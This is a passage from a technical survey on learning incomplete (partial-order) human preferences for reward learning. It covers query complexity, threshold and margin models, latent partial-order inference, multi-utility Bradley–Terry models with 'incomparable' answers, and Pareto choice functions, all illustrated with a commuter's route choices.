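These five routes make ten pairs, but six answers are enough to determine the order. If the commuter ranks A++ over A+, A+ over A, and A over C, transitivity supplies three more comparisons. A "neither" can also follow from other answers. If the commuter says "neither" for B against A++ and for B against A, B must be unranked against A+ too. If B beat A+, it would also beat A, and if A+ beat B, A++ would beat B too. The only pair left is B and C, which requires the sixth answer.

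The learner can't skip any of the six comparisons. *The asymptotic complexity of partial sorting* (Heitzig, 2018) proves that an algorithm has to ask about a pair whenever changing the answer for that pair alone would leave another valid partial order, because it couldn't otherwise tell the two orders apart. This applies to ranked pairs with no other item ranked between them, and to unranked pairs that the person could rank without forcing any other pair to be ranked.

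The learner doesn't know in advance which pairs these are, so even the best strategy usually asks some unnecessary questions. If every partial order of five items is equally likely, about 7.96 of the ten pairs are necessary on average, and the best strategy asks about 8.74. Heitzig shows that for large n the average is about n²/4 questions, or half of all pairs, because almost all large partial orders have a quarter of the items on the top level, half in the middle and a quarter at the bottom. The learner has to compare the middle level with the other two, and the remaining relations follow from those answers.

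A person's preferences may leave far fewer pairs unranked than a typical partial order does. Daskalakis, Karp and colleagues (2007), in *Sorting and Selection in Posets*, measure how incomplete an order is by its width, the size of the largest group of items that are all unranked against each other. The commuter's order has width 2. With no limit on the width, the learner may have to ask about all n(n − 1)/2 pairs, because every pair might be unranked.

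A small width helps because, by Dilworth's theorem, an order of width w can be split into w fully ranked chains. To add a new item, the learner can run a binary search on each chain. In a chain of 1,000 routes, it needs about ten questions to find the lowest route that beats the new one, and about ten more to find the highest route that the new one beats. The routes in between are unranked against the new one. Adding n items this way takes on the order of wn log n questions.

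Daskalakis and colleagues reduce this to the order of n(log n + w) by using fewer questions for insertions that rule out few possible orders. No algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor, because each answer has only three possible values and fewer answers could not distinguish all the partial orders of width w. Ignoring constant factors, 1,000 items with a width of 5 need about 15,000 questions, compared with about 50,000 for simple insertion. Asking about every pair would take 499,500. Working out which questions to ask may still take a lot of computation. Finding only the options that nothing else beats takes on the order of wn questions.

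#### Gaps in the order and gaps in the record

Computer scientists also use partial orders to study ordinary sorting, where every pair has a ranking. Daskalakis and colleagues point out that the partial order in that setting records what the algorithm has determined so far, so an unranked pair is one whose relation is not yet known (the epistemic reading). In their own problem, some pairs are unranked in the very order that the algorithm has to recover (the ontic reading).

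Partway through, the learner has gaps of both kinds. The commuter may have answered "neither" for B and A++, while the learner has yet to ask about B and C. The learner can tell these pairs apart only if it stores the "neither" answers as well as the rankings it has found. If it does, only the inherent gaps remain by the end. The output can therefore represent a commuter with no settled w, which none of the reward sets in the earlier sections could do without an added interpretation.

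The method depends on what people mean by "neither". The orders in this work contain no ties, so if an indifferent person says "neither", the learner records the pair as incomparable. Daskalakis and colleagues show that allowing ties adds negligible overhead, but the person then needs a separate answer for "equally good". Someone who has a preference but can't work it out on the spot would need a further answer.

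### Cutting a table of win rates

Most datasets contain only forced choices. One way to recover a partial order from them is to compute how often people choose x over y for each pair, and rank x above y only if that rate reaches a threshold α. Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2018) describe this method in *A Margin-based MLE for Crowdsourced Partial Ranking* and point out that it needs many comparisons of every pair and that there is no principled way to choose α.

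The threshold can determine whether the same choices look like indifference or incomparability. The commuter in the previous section who drew a new weight for every choice picked A+ over A almost always, A+ over B 87% of the time, and A over B half the time. A threshold of 80% ranks A+ above both other routes and leaves only A and B unranked, as we would expect from someone who finds A and B equally good. A threshold of 90% also leaves A+ and B unranked, as we would expect from someone who finds A and B incomparable.

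Scarce data can also leave pairs unranked. Suppose someone prefers x to y and picks it 95% of the time. With five comparisons and a 90% threshold, all five choices have to agree, so the learner leaves the pair unranked 23% of the time. With 500 comparisons this almost never happens. If nobody has compared the pair, it stays unranked because there is no choice rate to check against the threshold.

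Applying a threshold to the comparisons may not produce a partial order. If people pick x over y 92% of the time, y over z 92% of the time and x over z 85% of the time, a 90% threshold keeps the first two rankings but drops x over z, which transitivity requires.

### Treating close scores as incomparable

Margin models avoid this problem by giving each item a score s and ranking x above y only if s(x) − s(y) is greater than a margin λ. The resulting order is always transitive, because differences in score add up. The learner can also compare two items that were never compared directly, as long as other comparisons connect them. Under the Bradley–Terry model, ranking x above y only if its predicted win rate against y is above 90% is the same as using a margin of log 9, or about 2.2.

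Forced choices can't determine λ, so the analyst has to pick it. Xu and colleagues instead estimate it from data in which people can also answer "I can't decide". In their model, each comparison of x and y adds random noise to x's score minus y's score. The person picks x if the result is above λ, picks y if it is below −λ, and otherwise can't decide. For example, if people can't decide between two items with equal scores 60% of the time, the Bradley–Terry version gives λ = log 4, or about 1.39. Xu and colleagues prove that fitting the scores and λ together is a convex problem, so a standard algorithm finds the best fit.

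The model treats items as incomparable when they are "too similar". But the commuter can rank the similar routes A+ and A, and can't rank the very different routes A+ and B. As with the fixed-threshold model in the previous section, the routes' scores at w = 0.5 can't produce this pattern.

Other scores could produce it for these three routes by placing B halfway between A and A+. No scores work once we add A++. In the chain A++ over A+ over A, each step has to be larger than λ, so A++ and A are more than 2λ apart and B can't be within λ of both. A margin model therefore can't describe anyone who ranks three options in a chain but leaves a fourth unranked against all of them.

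Scarce data can also affect the gaps in a margin model, because analysts with few comparisons often shrink the scores towards a common average. A rarely compared item then falls within the margin of many others.

An "I can't decide" answer can mean several things. Xu and colleagues describe a website, Allourideas, where people who choose this answer can explain that they like both ideas, think the two are the same, like neither, or don't know enough about them. Those explanations would help separate indifference from ignorance, but the margin model codes them all the same way.

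### Hidden partial orders

Another approach assumes that the person's order leaves some pairs unranked, and models the complete rankings that person would produce. A linear extension of a partial order is a complete ranking that respects every comparison in it. If we leave out A++ again, the commuter's order has three linear extensions. C always comes last, and B can come before A+, between A+ and A, or after A. In the simplest model, each observed ranking is a random draw from these three.

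Suppose the commuter gives the ranking A+, A, B, C three times. The commuter's true order produces this ranking with probability 1/3 each time, so its likelihood is 1/27. A complete order with the same ranking produces it every time, so its likelihood is 1, which is 27 times higher even though the order is wrong. If the fourth ranking has B before A, the complete order becomes impossible. When people don't make mistakes, seeing a pair in both directions proves that it is unranked, and seeing it repeatedly in one direction is evidence that it is ranked. But a commuter who always lists the faster of two incomparable routes first would never reverse them.

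Two papers from 2026 develop this approach. In May, *A Differentiable Bayesian Relaxation for Latent Partial-Order Inference* (Li, Sun and colleagues) made the computation faster. In June, *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* (Li, Nicholls and colleagues) extended the model to groups of people whose orders differ but have something in common.

Both papers give each item several hidden scores, and rank x above y only if x scores higher on all of them. This is the unanimity rule, with each score as a utility. One score produces a complete ranking. For n ≥ 4 items, n/2 scores (rounded down) are enough to produce any partial order. The learner puts a prior on the scores and uses the observed rankings to compute the probability of each comparison.

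Counting the linear extensions of a large order is very slow, so both papers use a version of the model that builds a ranking one item at a time. At each step it chooses among the items that no remaining item beats, favouring those that beat many others. The order also changes in jumps as the scores change, so the learner can't improve the scores by following a gradient. The May paper therefore replaces the yes-or-no test of whether x is ahead on every score with a number between 0 and 1 that changes smoothly with the scores.

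#### Allowing for mistakes

Real rankings contain mistakes, and the June paper models them in several ways. In the simplest, an item "jumps the queue" with probability p at each step, meaning the next item is chosen at random from all those that remain. With only two items, the person picks the better one with probability 1 − p/2 if the pair is ranked, and either one with probability 1/2 if it isn't.

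Under this model, the learner would wrongly infer that the commuter who picks A+ over B 87% of the time prefers A+, because that rate is much closer to a ranking with occasional mistakes than to an even split. Suppose the commuter makes 50 choices from each of the three pairs of A+, A and B. An order that ranks A+ above B, with p = 0.13, makes these choices about 40,000 times as probable as an order that leaves A+ and B unranked does. The learner recovers the gap only if the person picks each option in an unranked pair about half the time.

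#### How well the methods recover known orders

Both papers test their methods on rankings simulated from known orders. They report precision, the share of inferred comparisons that are real, and recall, the share of real comparisons that the method finds. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The June paper simulated five people ranking ten items, with 5, 10 or 20 lists from each person. It varied the length of the lists, the rate of mistakes, how similar the people were, and the model of behaviour, for 162 combinations in all. The fitted model always matched the one that generated the data, so the results show what the method can do when its assumptions hold. List length made the largest difference:

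| Items per list | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.343 | 0.684 | 0.457 |
| 5 | 0.649 | 0.669 | 0.659 |
| 10 | 0.809 | 0.814 | 0.811 |

Increasing the number of lists from 5 to 20 raised F1 from 0.531 to 0.688, and increasing the rate of mistakes from 1% to 10% lowered it from 0.623 to 0.590. Lists of two items are pairwise comparisons, the kind of data that most reward learning from human feedback uses. Ten items make 45 pairs, so a person who supplies at most 20 comparisons leaves most pairs untested. Only about a third of the comparisons inferred from such data were real. This method often inferred false rankings where data was missing, whereas a threshold tends to leave those pairs unranked.

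The May paper used orders of 5 to 100 items and chose rankings that showed as many unranked pairs as possible in both directions. In one setting with 30 items, the smooth version reached an F1 of 0.990 in about 33 minutes, compared with 0.998 in about three hours for the exact version. A faster approximation could handle 100 items. In its best run, it found 3,484 of the 3,697 real comparisons and added 58 false ones.

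#### Coverage of unranked pairs

These results depend on the data containing the reversals. Li and colleagues define incomparable-pair coverage as the share of truly unranked pairs that appear in both directions in the data. In a test with 30 items, raising coverage from 70% to 100% gave the two sampling methods an almost perfect F1 and cut every method's prediction error on new rankings to about a third, while running times barely changed. An unranked pair that appears in only one direction looks exactly like a ranked one, so a better algorithm can't make up for the missing reversal.

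Coverage helps explain results, but nobody can compute it for a real person. The analyst would already need to know which pairs are unranked to know which pairs should appear in both directions.

Reversals can also be rare in practice. Both papers use records that list, in order, the actions AI agents took to set up cloud computing services. The June paper has 60 successful records from six tasks. In the simplest task, no unranked pair appears in both directions across 11 records, so coverage is 0%. Coverage in three of the other tasks is 25%, 53% and 56%. When Li and colleagues added simulated records to bring coverage to 100%, their method recovered five of the six orders exactly and the sixth with a small error. They also report near-perfect results from the original records. This is possible partly because the tasks share many actions, so a reversal in one task can be evidence about another.

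On 54 of these records, the exact method in the May paper had an average F1 of 0.99 and took 24 minutes. The smooth version scored 0.98 in five minutes. A general method for learning graphs, which doesn't use several hidden scores, scored 0.56.

#### Precedence, status and preference

In the cloud orders, one action ranks above another if it has to happen first, not because anyone prefers it. An agent must create a private network before it can add a virtual switch or a security group, but it can add those two in either order. Experts wrote down the true orders, so researchers can check whether a pair left unranked in a recovered order is truly unordered. No further information would rank a truly unordered pair, because the task allows either order.

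The May paper's other real dataset, on social status, consists of 68 lists of witnesses to royal documents from 1134 to 1138. The lists name 45 witnesses in all, roughly in order of rank. There is no known true order, so Li and colleagues compare models by WAIC, an estimate of how badly a model would predict new data. The best partial-order model scored 957, against 1,589 for the best model based on complete rankings. This is good evidence that a single ranking doesn't describe the lists well, but it can't confirm any particular gap in the partial order.

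The June paper comes closer to preferences. In one dataset, 46 listeners made 1,380 choices between pairs of sounds, and about 80% of the listeners made some cyclic choices. A model that sorts listeners into groups, each with its own partial order, had a WAIC of 1,594, compared with 2,047 for the best mixture of complete rankings (lower is better). In several groups' orders, many sounds shared the top level, with no ranking among them, and a few sounds were clearly lower. However, the original study's title includes the question "How human are sounds?", which suggests that listeners were judging how human the sounds seemed, not which they liked.

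In the other dataset, 111 people in Ghana ranked small sets drawn from 13 sweet potato varieties. The grouped model again predicted better than a single partial order, with a WAIC of 314 against 388. But the orders it recovered were close to complete, and Li and colleagues were surprised that such a complex model did better.

Neither dataset shows that an individual finds two options incomparable. Each group's order combines several people's comparisons, so a pair may be unranked because those people disagree. The model also doesn't allow ties, so two sounds that a listener finds equally good are likely to end up unranked.

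### From an order to numbers

Planning algorithms need numbers, so a learner that has recovered an order must turn it into utilities. Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2025) study this step in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback*. They replace the reward in a decision process with a fixed number of steps by a preorder over trajectories. They don't assume that a hidden reward produced the preorder, and they let it leave some pairs of trajectories unranked because people often can't compare them.

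A set of utilities is compatible with the preorder if it generates the preorder under the unanimity rule. The representation theorems in the opening section show that such sets exist. Drago and colleagues prove that the smallest compatible set has as many utilities as the order dimension, which is the smallest number of complete rankings that agree on exactly the comparisons in the partial order. Numbering the items in each ranking from worst to best gives a utility.

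The commuter's five routes need two rankings:

- A++, A+, A, B, C
- B, A++, A+, A, C

They agree on everything except where B stands relative to A++, A+ and A.

Finding the smallest set is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently for every order. Under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can guarantee even a reasonable approximation. Drago and colleagues therefore propose a polynomial-time method that may return more utilities than necessary. It represents the order as a graph, which it covers with as few chains as possible. For each chain, it then builds a complete ranking that places the chain's members above everything they are unranked against. In the example, the chain A++, A+, A, C and the chain containing only B produce the two rankings above.

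The method returns as many utilities as the order's width, which can be much larger than its dimension. For example, a commuter might be unable to rank any two of 100 routes, each faster but less safe than the one before. Two rankings, one by speed and one by safety, are enough to represent this order, but the method returns 100 utilities, so the number of utilities doesn't show how many things the commuter cares about.

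#### Fitting a reward to the utilities

A utility for whole trajectories may not be a sum of rewards for single steps. Suppose a commuter can take either a bridge or a tunnel, and is happy with either one as long as they use the same one in both directions. If the state on the way home doesn't record the morning route, rewards for single steps can't express this preference. The morning reward for the bridge would have to be higher than for the tunnel if the commuter comes home over the bridge, and lower if they come home through the tunnel.

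Drago and colleagues choose the utilities and the rewards together. Their program keeps each complete ranking in order, with a minimum gap between neighbours, and sets the best trajectory to 1 and the worst to 0. Within those limits, it minimises the total squared difference between the utilities and the sums of rewards. If that minimum is η, replacing m utilities with rewards reduces performance by at most 2√(mη), under a measure that compares the two sets of undominated policies. When rewards can represent the order exactly, η is zero.

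#### Comparing policies without choosing utilities

An order over trajectories doesn't determine which policy is better, because a policy usually leads to several trajectories with different probabilities. The ranking can also depend on which compatible utilities the learner picks. Drago and colleagues therefore rank one policy above another only if that ranking holds under every compatible set of utilities.

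When the trajectories have a complete ranking, policy π ranks at least as high as π′ if, for every n, π is at least as likely as π′ to produce one of the n best trajectories. This can be checked in one pass down the ranking. For a partial order, π has to pass the same test for every linear extension, meaning every complete ranking consistent with the partial order, and there may be an enormous number of them. Drago and colleagues have no efficient algorithm for this case and conjecture that the problem is hard.

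There is a shortcut, however. The n best trajectories in a linear extension always form an upward-closed set, meaning that if a trajectory is in the set, so is everything ranked above it. Every upward-closed set also arises in this way. So π passes all the tests exactly when no upward-closed set is more probable under π′ than under π. Finding the set whose probability under π′ most exceeds its probability under π is a maximum-weight closure problem, which minimum-cut algorithms solve in time polynomial in the number of trajectories. The number of trajectories is a harder obstacle, because it can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

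The resulting order leaves some pairs of policies unranked even when the person can rank every trajectory. A commuter with w = 0.6 ranks the original routes A+, A, B, C, from best to worst. The test cannot rank taking B for certain against a policy that gives A+ or C with equal probability, because the mixed policy is more likely to produce the best route but B is more likely to produce one of the best three. The commuter still prefers B, which is worth 2.2, to the mixed policy, which is worth 1.69.

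The same thing can happen to the commuter with no settled w. This commuter ranks B above the opening section's lottery, which gives A with probability 0.58 and C otherwise, but the order of the four routes alone leaves that pair unranked. A learner that starts from the order of the trajectories can therefore leave pairs unranked that the person does rank, in addition to any pairs the person can't rank. It would need comparisons between lotteries to distinguish the two.

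## Learning several utilities from noisy comparisons and choices

A learner can also estimate a person's utilities directly instead of recovering a partial order, even from answers that contain mistakes. Each hypothesis is a list of utilities for one person, who leaves two options unranked when those utilities rank them differently. Separately, the learner may be unsure which list is correct. It can be 90% sure, for example, that the commuter has no ranking of A+ and B, which a probability distribution over single rewards cannot express.

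### A Bradley–Terry model with four answers

Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, extend the Bradley–Terry model to people who can decline to rank. A person sees two trajectories, x and y, and says that x is better, y is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. Developers who train rewards on comparisons usually throw away pairs that people couldn't rank. Drago and colleagues keep these pairs because they show where a person's objectives conflict. People sometimes also answer "incomparable" because they lack information or the question is confusing, but the model doesn't cover those cases.

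The person has d utilities, and δᵢ is x's lead over y on utility i, which is negative if x is behind. Each answer gets a score:

- x is better: (δ₁ + … + δ_d) / 2
- y is better: −(δ₁ + … + δ_d) / 2
- equally good: α
- incomparable: γ × spread(δ) + β

The spread is √(Σ(δᵢ − δ̄)²), where δ̄ is the average lead. It is zero when x leads by the same amount on every utility. With two utilities, it equals |δ₁ − δ₂|/√2. The probability of an answer is the exponential of its score, divided by the sum of the exponentials of all four scores.

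The number α sets how readily the person says "equally good", and β sets how readily they say "incomparable" when there is no conflict. The conflict sensitivity γ, which must be positive, sets how quickly "incomparable" becomes more likely as the leads diverge. With one utility, the spread is always zero, and removing the "incomparable" answer gives a model of ties that Roger Davidson published in 1970. Removing "equally good" as well gives the Bradley–Terry model.

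For the commuter, let the two utilities be speed and safety, with γ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.

| Pair (x and y) | Lead in speed | Lead in safety | x better | y better | Equally good | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 | −3 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 2.3% | 95.0% |
| A+ and B | 3.5 | −2.8 | 1.6% | 0.8% | 1.8% | 95.8% |
| A+ and A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 28% | 14% | 33% | 25% |
| A and C | 4 | 0.5 | 41% | 0.5% | 7% | 51% |

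For A and B, the leads cancel, so both preferences score 0. The spread is 6/√2, or about 4.24. Its exponential is about 70, compared with 1 for each preference and 1.65 for "equally good". Replacing A with A+ hardly changes the answers, as we would expect from someone who finds A and B incomparable.

The answers about A+ and A look erratic because the leads are small compared with the noise in the model. If we multiply every speed and safety score by ten, the commuter says 77% of the time that A+ is better.

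The last row shows a defect. Route A is faster and safer than C, yet the most likely answer is "incomparable". This happens because the spread measures how unequal the leads are, even when they all favor the same option, and A's lead over C is much larger on speed than on safety. Drago and colleagues prove that if β is at most 0 and γ is below 0.71 for two utilities or 0.61 for three, an option that is at least as good on every utility and better on one is always more likely to be preferred than to be judged "incomparable". But γ must also be large enough that "incomparable" is the most likely answer when each option is far ahead on some utility. That requires γ above 0 for two utilities and above 0.31 for three. With four or more, no value of γ meets both conditions.

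With two utilities and β = 0, the answer "x is better" is more likely than "incomparable" exactly when x has the higher weighted sum of utilities for every weight w within γ/√2 of 0.5. A γ of 0.28 therefore reproduces the commuter's range of 0.3 to 0.7, and a γ of 0.71 gives the range from 0 to 1, which is ordinary dominance. The table's γ of 1 gives a range from −0.21 to 1.21. Weights below 0 or above 1 treat speed or safety as bad, which is how C can avoid losing to A. With γ = 0.28, "incomparable" is still the most likely answer for B against either A or A+, at about 48%, and the commuter says that A is better than C 72% of the time.

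### Fitting the model

The learner looks for the utilities and parameters that make the recorded answers most probable. For a Bradley–Terry model with a linear reward, this problem is convex, so a solution that no small change can improve is the best one overall. Drago and colleagues prove that the problem is never convex for a reasonable model with these four answers once a person has two or more utilities. A model counts as reasonable if it makes a preference most likely when one option is far ahead on every utility, "equally good" most likely when the utilities match, and "incomparable" most likely when each option is far ahead on at least one utility.

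Their proof considers a line along which x gains on one utility exactly what it loses on another, so δ = (t, −t). Suppose each answer's negative log-probability is convex in t.

1. "Incomparable" must be the most likely of four answers at both ends of the line, so its probability there is above 1/4. A convex function that levels off at both ends is constant, so this probability is the same all along the line.
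2. In the middle, "equally good" must be more likely than "incomparable", so the constant is below 1/2.
3. At the ends, "equally good" must be less likely than "incomparable". Convexity allows it to fall from its level in the middle only if it falls all the way to zero.
4. The two preferences then share the remaining probability at the ends. This remainder is more than 1/2 and neither preference can exceed "incomparable", so both stay above zero, and by the argument in step 1 both are constant.
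5. The four probabilities add up to 1, so "equally good" must be constant too. It would then be zero in the middle, where it has to be the most likely answer.

An algorithm may therefore settle on utilities that are only locally best. If the learner does find the best fit to N comparisons, the error in its predicted answer probabilities, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, is at most on the order of d^1.5 × k/√N, where k is the number of features that describe a trajectory. This expression leaves out logarithmic factors and limits on the size of the parameters. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the bound. At a local optimum, the bound has an additional term that is proportional to how often the person answers "incomparable" and doesn't shrink with more data.

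With two utilities, Drago and colleagues can avoid the extra term by dividing the problem into convex pieces, solving each one and keeping the best solution. For a fixed number of features, the number of pieces grows only polynomially with N. They leave the case of three or more utilities open.

#### Which utilities the answers determine

A learner that predicts every answer correctly may still have the wrong utilities, because the four scores depend only on the total lead and the spread. If the comparisons are varied enough, the answers always determine the total of the utilities. What else the answers determine depends on the number of utilities.

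With two utilities, the answers also determine the difference between them, except for its scale and sign. The scale is ambiguous because stretching the difference and reducing γ in proportion leaves every score unchanged. For example, a commuter with γ = 0.28 who compares speed with safety gives the same answers as one with γ = 0.71 who compares two blends, with w = 0.3 and w = 0.7. This ambiguity does little harm, because ordinary dominance on the two blends gives the same order as the range of w from 0.3 to 0.7.

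Drago and colleagues fix γ at a chosen value when fitting the model. If the learner then infers the person's gaps from the fitted utilities by ordinary dominance, the number it finds depends on this value. With γ fixed at 0.14, the same commuter's fitted utilities would be the blends at w = −0.5 and w = 1.5, which leave even A and C unranked. The paper avoids this by choosing a value at least as large as the person's own γ. Every policy that is best for some weighted average of the two fitted utilities is then also best for some weighted average of the true ones, though the learner may miss other policies that are undominated under the true utilities.

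With three or more utilities, infinitely many different lists produce the same answers. For example, replacing each of three utilities with two thirds of their total, minus that utility, leaves every total and spread unchanged but turns a lead of (3, 0, 0) into (−1, 2, 2). A person who finds x better in one respect and equal in the other two therefore gives the same answers as a person who finds x worse in one respect and better in the other two. Only the second person faces a conflict, but we can't tell the two people apart from any number of four-way answers. Drago and colleagues can still guarantee that policies chosen with nearly equal weights on the fitted utilities are undominated under the true ones.

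#### Reluctance and conflict

A person's answers about one pair can't show whether they say "incomparable" because of a strong conflict or because they say it easily. The commuter in the table, with γ = 1 and β = 0, says "incomparable" about A and B 95% of the time. Someone with γ = 1.5 and β = −2.12 is more sensitive to conflict but more reluctant to say "incomparable". These two effects cancel for A and B, so this person also says it 95% of the time.

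The learner can separate the two by asking about a pair with the same conflict on a different scale. Halving the leads to (1.5, −1.5), perhaps because the trip is half as long, also halves the conflict part of the score but leaves β unchanged. The first commuter now says "incomparable" 70% of the time and the reluctant one 44%. The identifiability theorem requires at least one such scaled pair and at least k(k + 1)/2 different comparisons, which is three for two features.

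The theory assumes that the learner knows the number of utilities. Drago and colleagues argue that an engineer usually knows which criteria matter, such as speed and safety, and can tell the person to consider them. If the number isn't known, the learner could try several and keep the one that best predicts answers it hasn't seen. However, finding the smallest number that fits a given order is as hard as computing its order dimension.

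### Choosing a set of acceptable options

A person can look at a whole menu and say which options they would accept, instead of comparing two at a time. A choice function describes this behaviour by mapping each menu to the options the person keeps. From A, A+, B and C, the commuter keeps A+ and B. Rejecting A means that something on the menu is better, though the commuter doesn't have to say what. The usual assumption is that the person keeps the options that are Pareto-undominated on a hidden list of utilities.

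Pfannschmidt and Hüllermeier (2020), in *Learning Choice Functions via Pareto-Embeddings*, train a neural network that takes an option's features and returns its utilities. For each option the person kept, the loss penalises any other option on the menu that is ahead, or nearly ahead, of it on every utility. For each option the person rejected, the loss uses the option that comes closest to dominating it and penalises each utility on which that option isn't clearly ahead. Two further loss terms encourage similar options to have similar utilities and keep the utilities near zero.

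They tested the network on 14 benchmark problems from multi-criteria optimisation, most with 40,960 menus of ten options. The score averages the share of kept options and the share of rejected options that the network identified correctly, so random guessing scores 50%. With two utilities, the network scored above 90% on five problems and beat random guessing on all 14. However, it returns only one list of utilities, with no measure of uncertainty.

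#### Credible bands around each utility

Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga (2023), in *Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes*, put a probability distribution over the utilities. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions, and here it makes similar options likely to have similar utilities. Each utility has its own process. For a menu of two options, the model gives

- P(keep only x) = Φ(δ₁/σ) × … × Φ(δ_d/σ)
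- P(keep only y) = Φ(−δ₁/σ) × … × Φ(−δ_d/σ)
- P(keep both) = 1 − P(keep only x) − P(keep only y),

where σ measures the noise and Φ is the same function as in the forced-choice lemma. With σ = 0.1, the commuter keeps only A+ from a menu of A+ and A 98% of the time, and practically always keeps both A+ and B.

The learner combines the observed choices with the prior to get a best estimate of each utility and a credible band around it. In one simulation, the bands narrowed when the number of menus rose from 50 to 150. They were wider for menus of five options than for menus of three, because a longer menu has more options that could be better than a rejected one.

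Benavoli and colleagues' 2025 paper, which contains the forced-choice lemma, gives a worked example. Each option is a number between 1 and 9, and the person has two hidden utilities. Option 6.8 has utilities of 9.47 and 3.05, and option 2.8 has 7.25 and 1.79, so the person choosing between them keeps only 6.8. Option 5.2 has 9.1 and 8.88, which is worse than 6.8 on the first utility and better on the second, so the person keeps both 5.2 and 6.8. From 100 such choices among 60 options, the learner recovered the shape of both utilities, with a 95% band around each.

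The gap between two options on each utility is part of the person's preferences, and the width of the bands shows how uncertain the learner is about that gap. Suppose a learner estimates that A+ leads B by 3.5 on one utility, with a standard deviation of 1, and trails by 2.8 on the other, with a standard deviation of 2. If the errors are normal and independent, there is an 8% chance that A+ is really ahead on both, and almost no chance that B is. The learner is therefore 92% sure that the commuter can't rank the two routes. More data could raise that figure towards 100%, whereas more data about a person with one reward would normally move a learner towards a ranking.

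The numerical values of the recovered utilities have only limited meaning. If the person makes no mistakes, applying any increasing transformation to a utility, such as squaring a positive one, leaves their choices unchanged. The choices can therefore show which routes dominate which, but not how the person would rank lotteries over routes. Noisy answers reveal more, because the frequency of mistakes depends on how far apart the routes' utilities are.

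The result also depends on the rule that turns utilities into choices. Besides Pareto dominance, Benavoli and colleagues describe a rule under which the person keeps only options that are best on at least one utility. The two rules agree on two-option menus without ties but can differ on larger ones. Route D from an earlier example scores 2.2 on both speed and safety. On a menu with A and B, neither dominates D, but D is not the best on either score, so the person keeps it under the Pareto rule and rejects it under the other.

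#### Finding the number of utilities

The Gaussian-process model doesn't require the number of utilities to be set in advance. Benavoli and colleagues start with one utility and add more until predictions of choices left out of the data stop improving. When they simulated 50 three-option menus from two utilities, the measure of fit was −882 with one utility, −34 with two and −42 with three (higher is better), so the method selected two.

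They also used five datasets in which each item has three measured outcomes, such as roughness, strength and elongation in 3D printing. They treated the outcomes as utilities and simulated choices between pairs of items by the Pareto rule. The method selected three utilities on every dataset in all five repetitions, and predicted 88% to 93% of the held-out choices. For comparison, they trained three single-answer models on the same pairs. These models scored 73% to 84% when they settled each incomparable pair by a coin toss, and 80% to 93% when they chose the item that was better on two of the three outcomes. With the second rule, one of the models beat the choice-function model on one dataset.

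The data in these tests came from several utilities and contained no ties. A person who finds two options equally good would also keep both, and the model handles this badly. If the options have identical values on two utilities, the formula gives only a 50% chance of keeping both. When a person keeps both every time, a learner can fit the data better by pushing the utilities in opposite directions, which leads it to infer a conflict the person doesn't have.

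The bands also don't include the person's own uncertainty. Benavoli and colleagues describe a shopper who can't choose between laptops because she doesn't know whether she will use the machine for simulations or office work. They represent her with several utilities, just like a shopper torn between speed and weight. A learner could therefore fit two utilities to the first shopper with very narrow bands, even though she would have a single ranking once she knew her plans.

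### Several rewards without any gaps

A model with several rewards can still be complete, meaning that it ranks every pair of options. In *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, Cherukuri and Lala (2025) give each trajectory a list of rewards but assume that one hidden weighting w governs the person's answers. The answers then follow the Bradley–Terry model for the single reward w₁r₁ + … + w_dr_d. In this model, a commuter who weights speed and safety equally is exactly indifferent between A and B and prefers A+ to both.

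Cherukuri and Lala show that a number of comparisons proportional to d/ε² is enough to estimate the weighting to within an error of order ε. They treat the differences on each objective as known inputs to a logistic regression. If the learner also had to discover the objectives, it could recover only the weighted sum from the answers, because any other objectives and weights with the same sum would fit equally well. The paper also describes a cone of admissible weightings that resembles the commuter's range, but the cone's width doesn't represent a person who can't rank two trajectories, because each preference still comes from one weighting.

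Drago and colleagues describe other methods that avoid incomparability through the choice of question. In some, the person judges which trajectory is better under a given weighting. In others, the person judges each objective separately, such as how helpful an answer is and how harmful. A commuter with no settled weighting w could still say which route is faster and which is safer. The learner could then recover both utilities, but not which trade-offs the commuter accepts.

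#### Rewards in order of priority

Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, assume that people consider one reward at a time. The most important reward decides the comparison if the options differ on it by more than a threshold. If they don't, the next reward decides, and so on. With noise, the probability that x is significantly better on reward i is

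1 / (1 + exp(−aᵢ(δᵢ − εᵢ))),

where εᵢ is the threshold and aᵢ measures consistency. The probability of preferring x is the sum, over all the rewards, of the chance that x wins on that reward and that no earlier reward showed a significant difference. The learner estimates the rewards, their order and the thresholds together.

Without thresholds or noise, this order is complete. A commuter who always puts safety first prefers B to A+. Such preferences violate the continuity assumption from the opening section, because no increase in speed can make up for any loss of safety. With thresholds, options that are close on every reward count as equally good, and the preferences can form a cycle.

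Suppose the safety threshold is 1 and three routes have (safety, speed) scores of (2.4, 5), (3, 3) and (3.6, 1). The first route beats the second on speed, and the second beats the third on speed, because the safety scores in each pair differ by only 0.6. But the third beats the first because its safety score is 1.2 higher. Hüyük and colleagues use an example with the same differences to show that no single reward can reproduce such preferences. The unanimity rule can't reproduce them either.

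They tested the method on simulated cancer treatment, where the aim was to keep the average white blood cell count above a limit and then to shrink the tumour. From 1,000 comparisons, it predicted new preferences with 92.4% accuracy, compared with 89.1% for a method that learns one reward from the same comparisons. The simulated expert preferred treatments planned with the learned rewards to those of the simulated clinicians 71.5% of the time, compared with 65.7% for the single-reward method. This expert did use ordered rewards, and broke ties at random. The results show the value of learning more than one reward, but the experiment doesn't test whether the method can represent a person who can't rank two treatments.

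### Equality and lopsided trade-offs

In *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025), the philosopher Kangyu Wang doubts that Pareto dominance can identify incomparable options. Wang divides multi-objective methods into two groups. Methods that combine the objectives into one number rank every pair of options, so they can't leave any incomparable. Methods that use Pareto dominance do leave pairs unranked, but Wang argues that these are often the wrong pairs.

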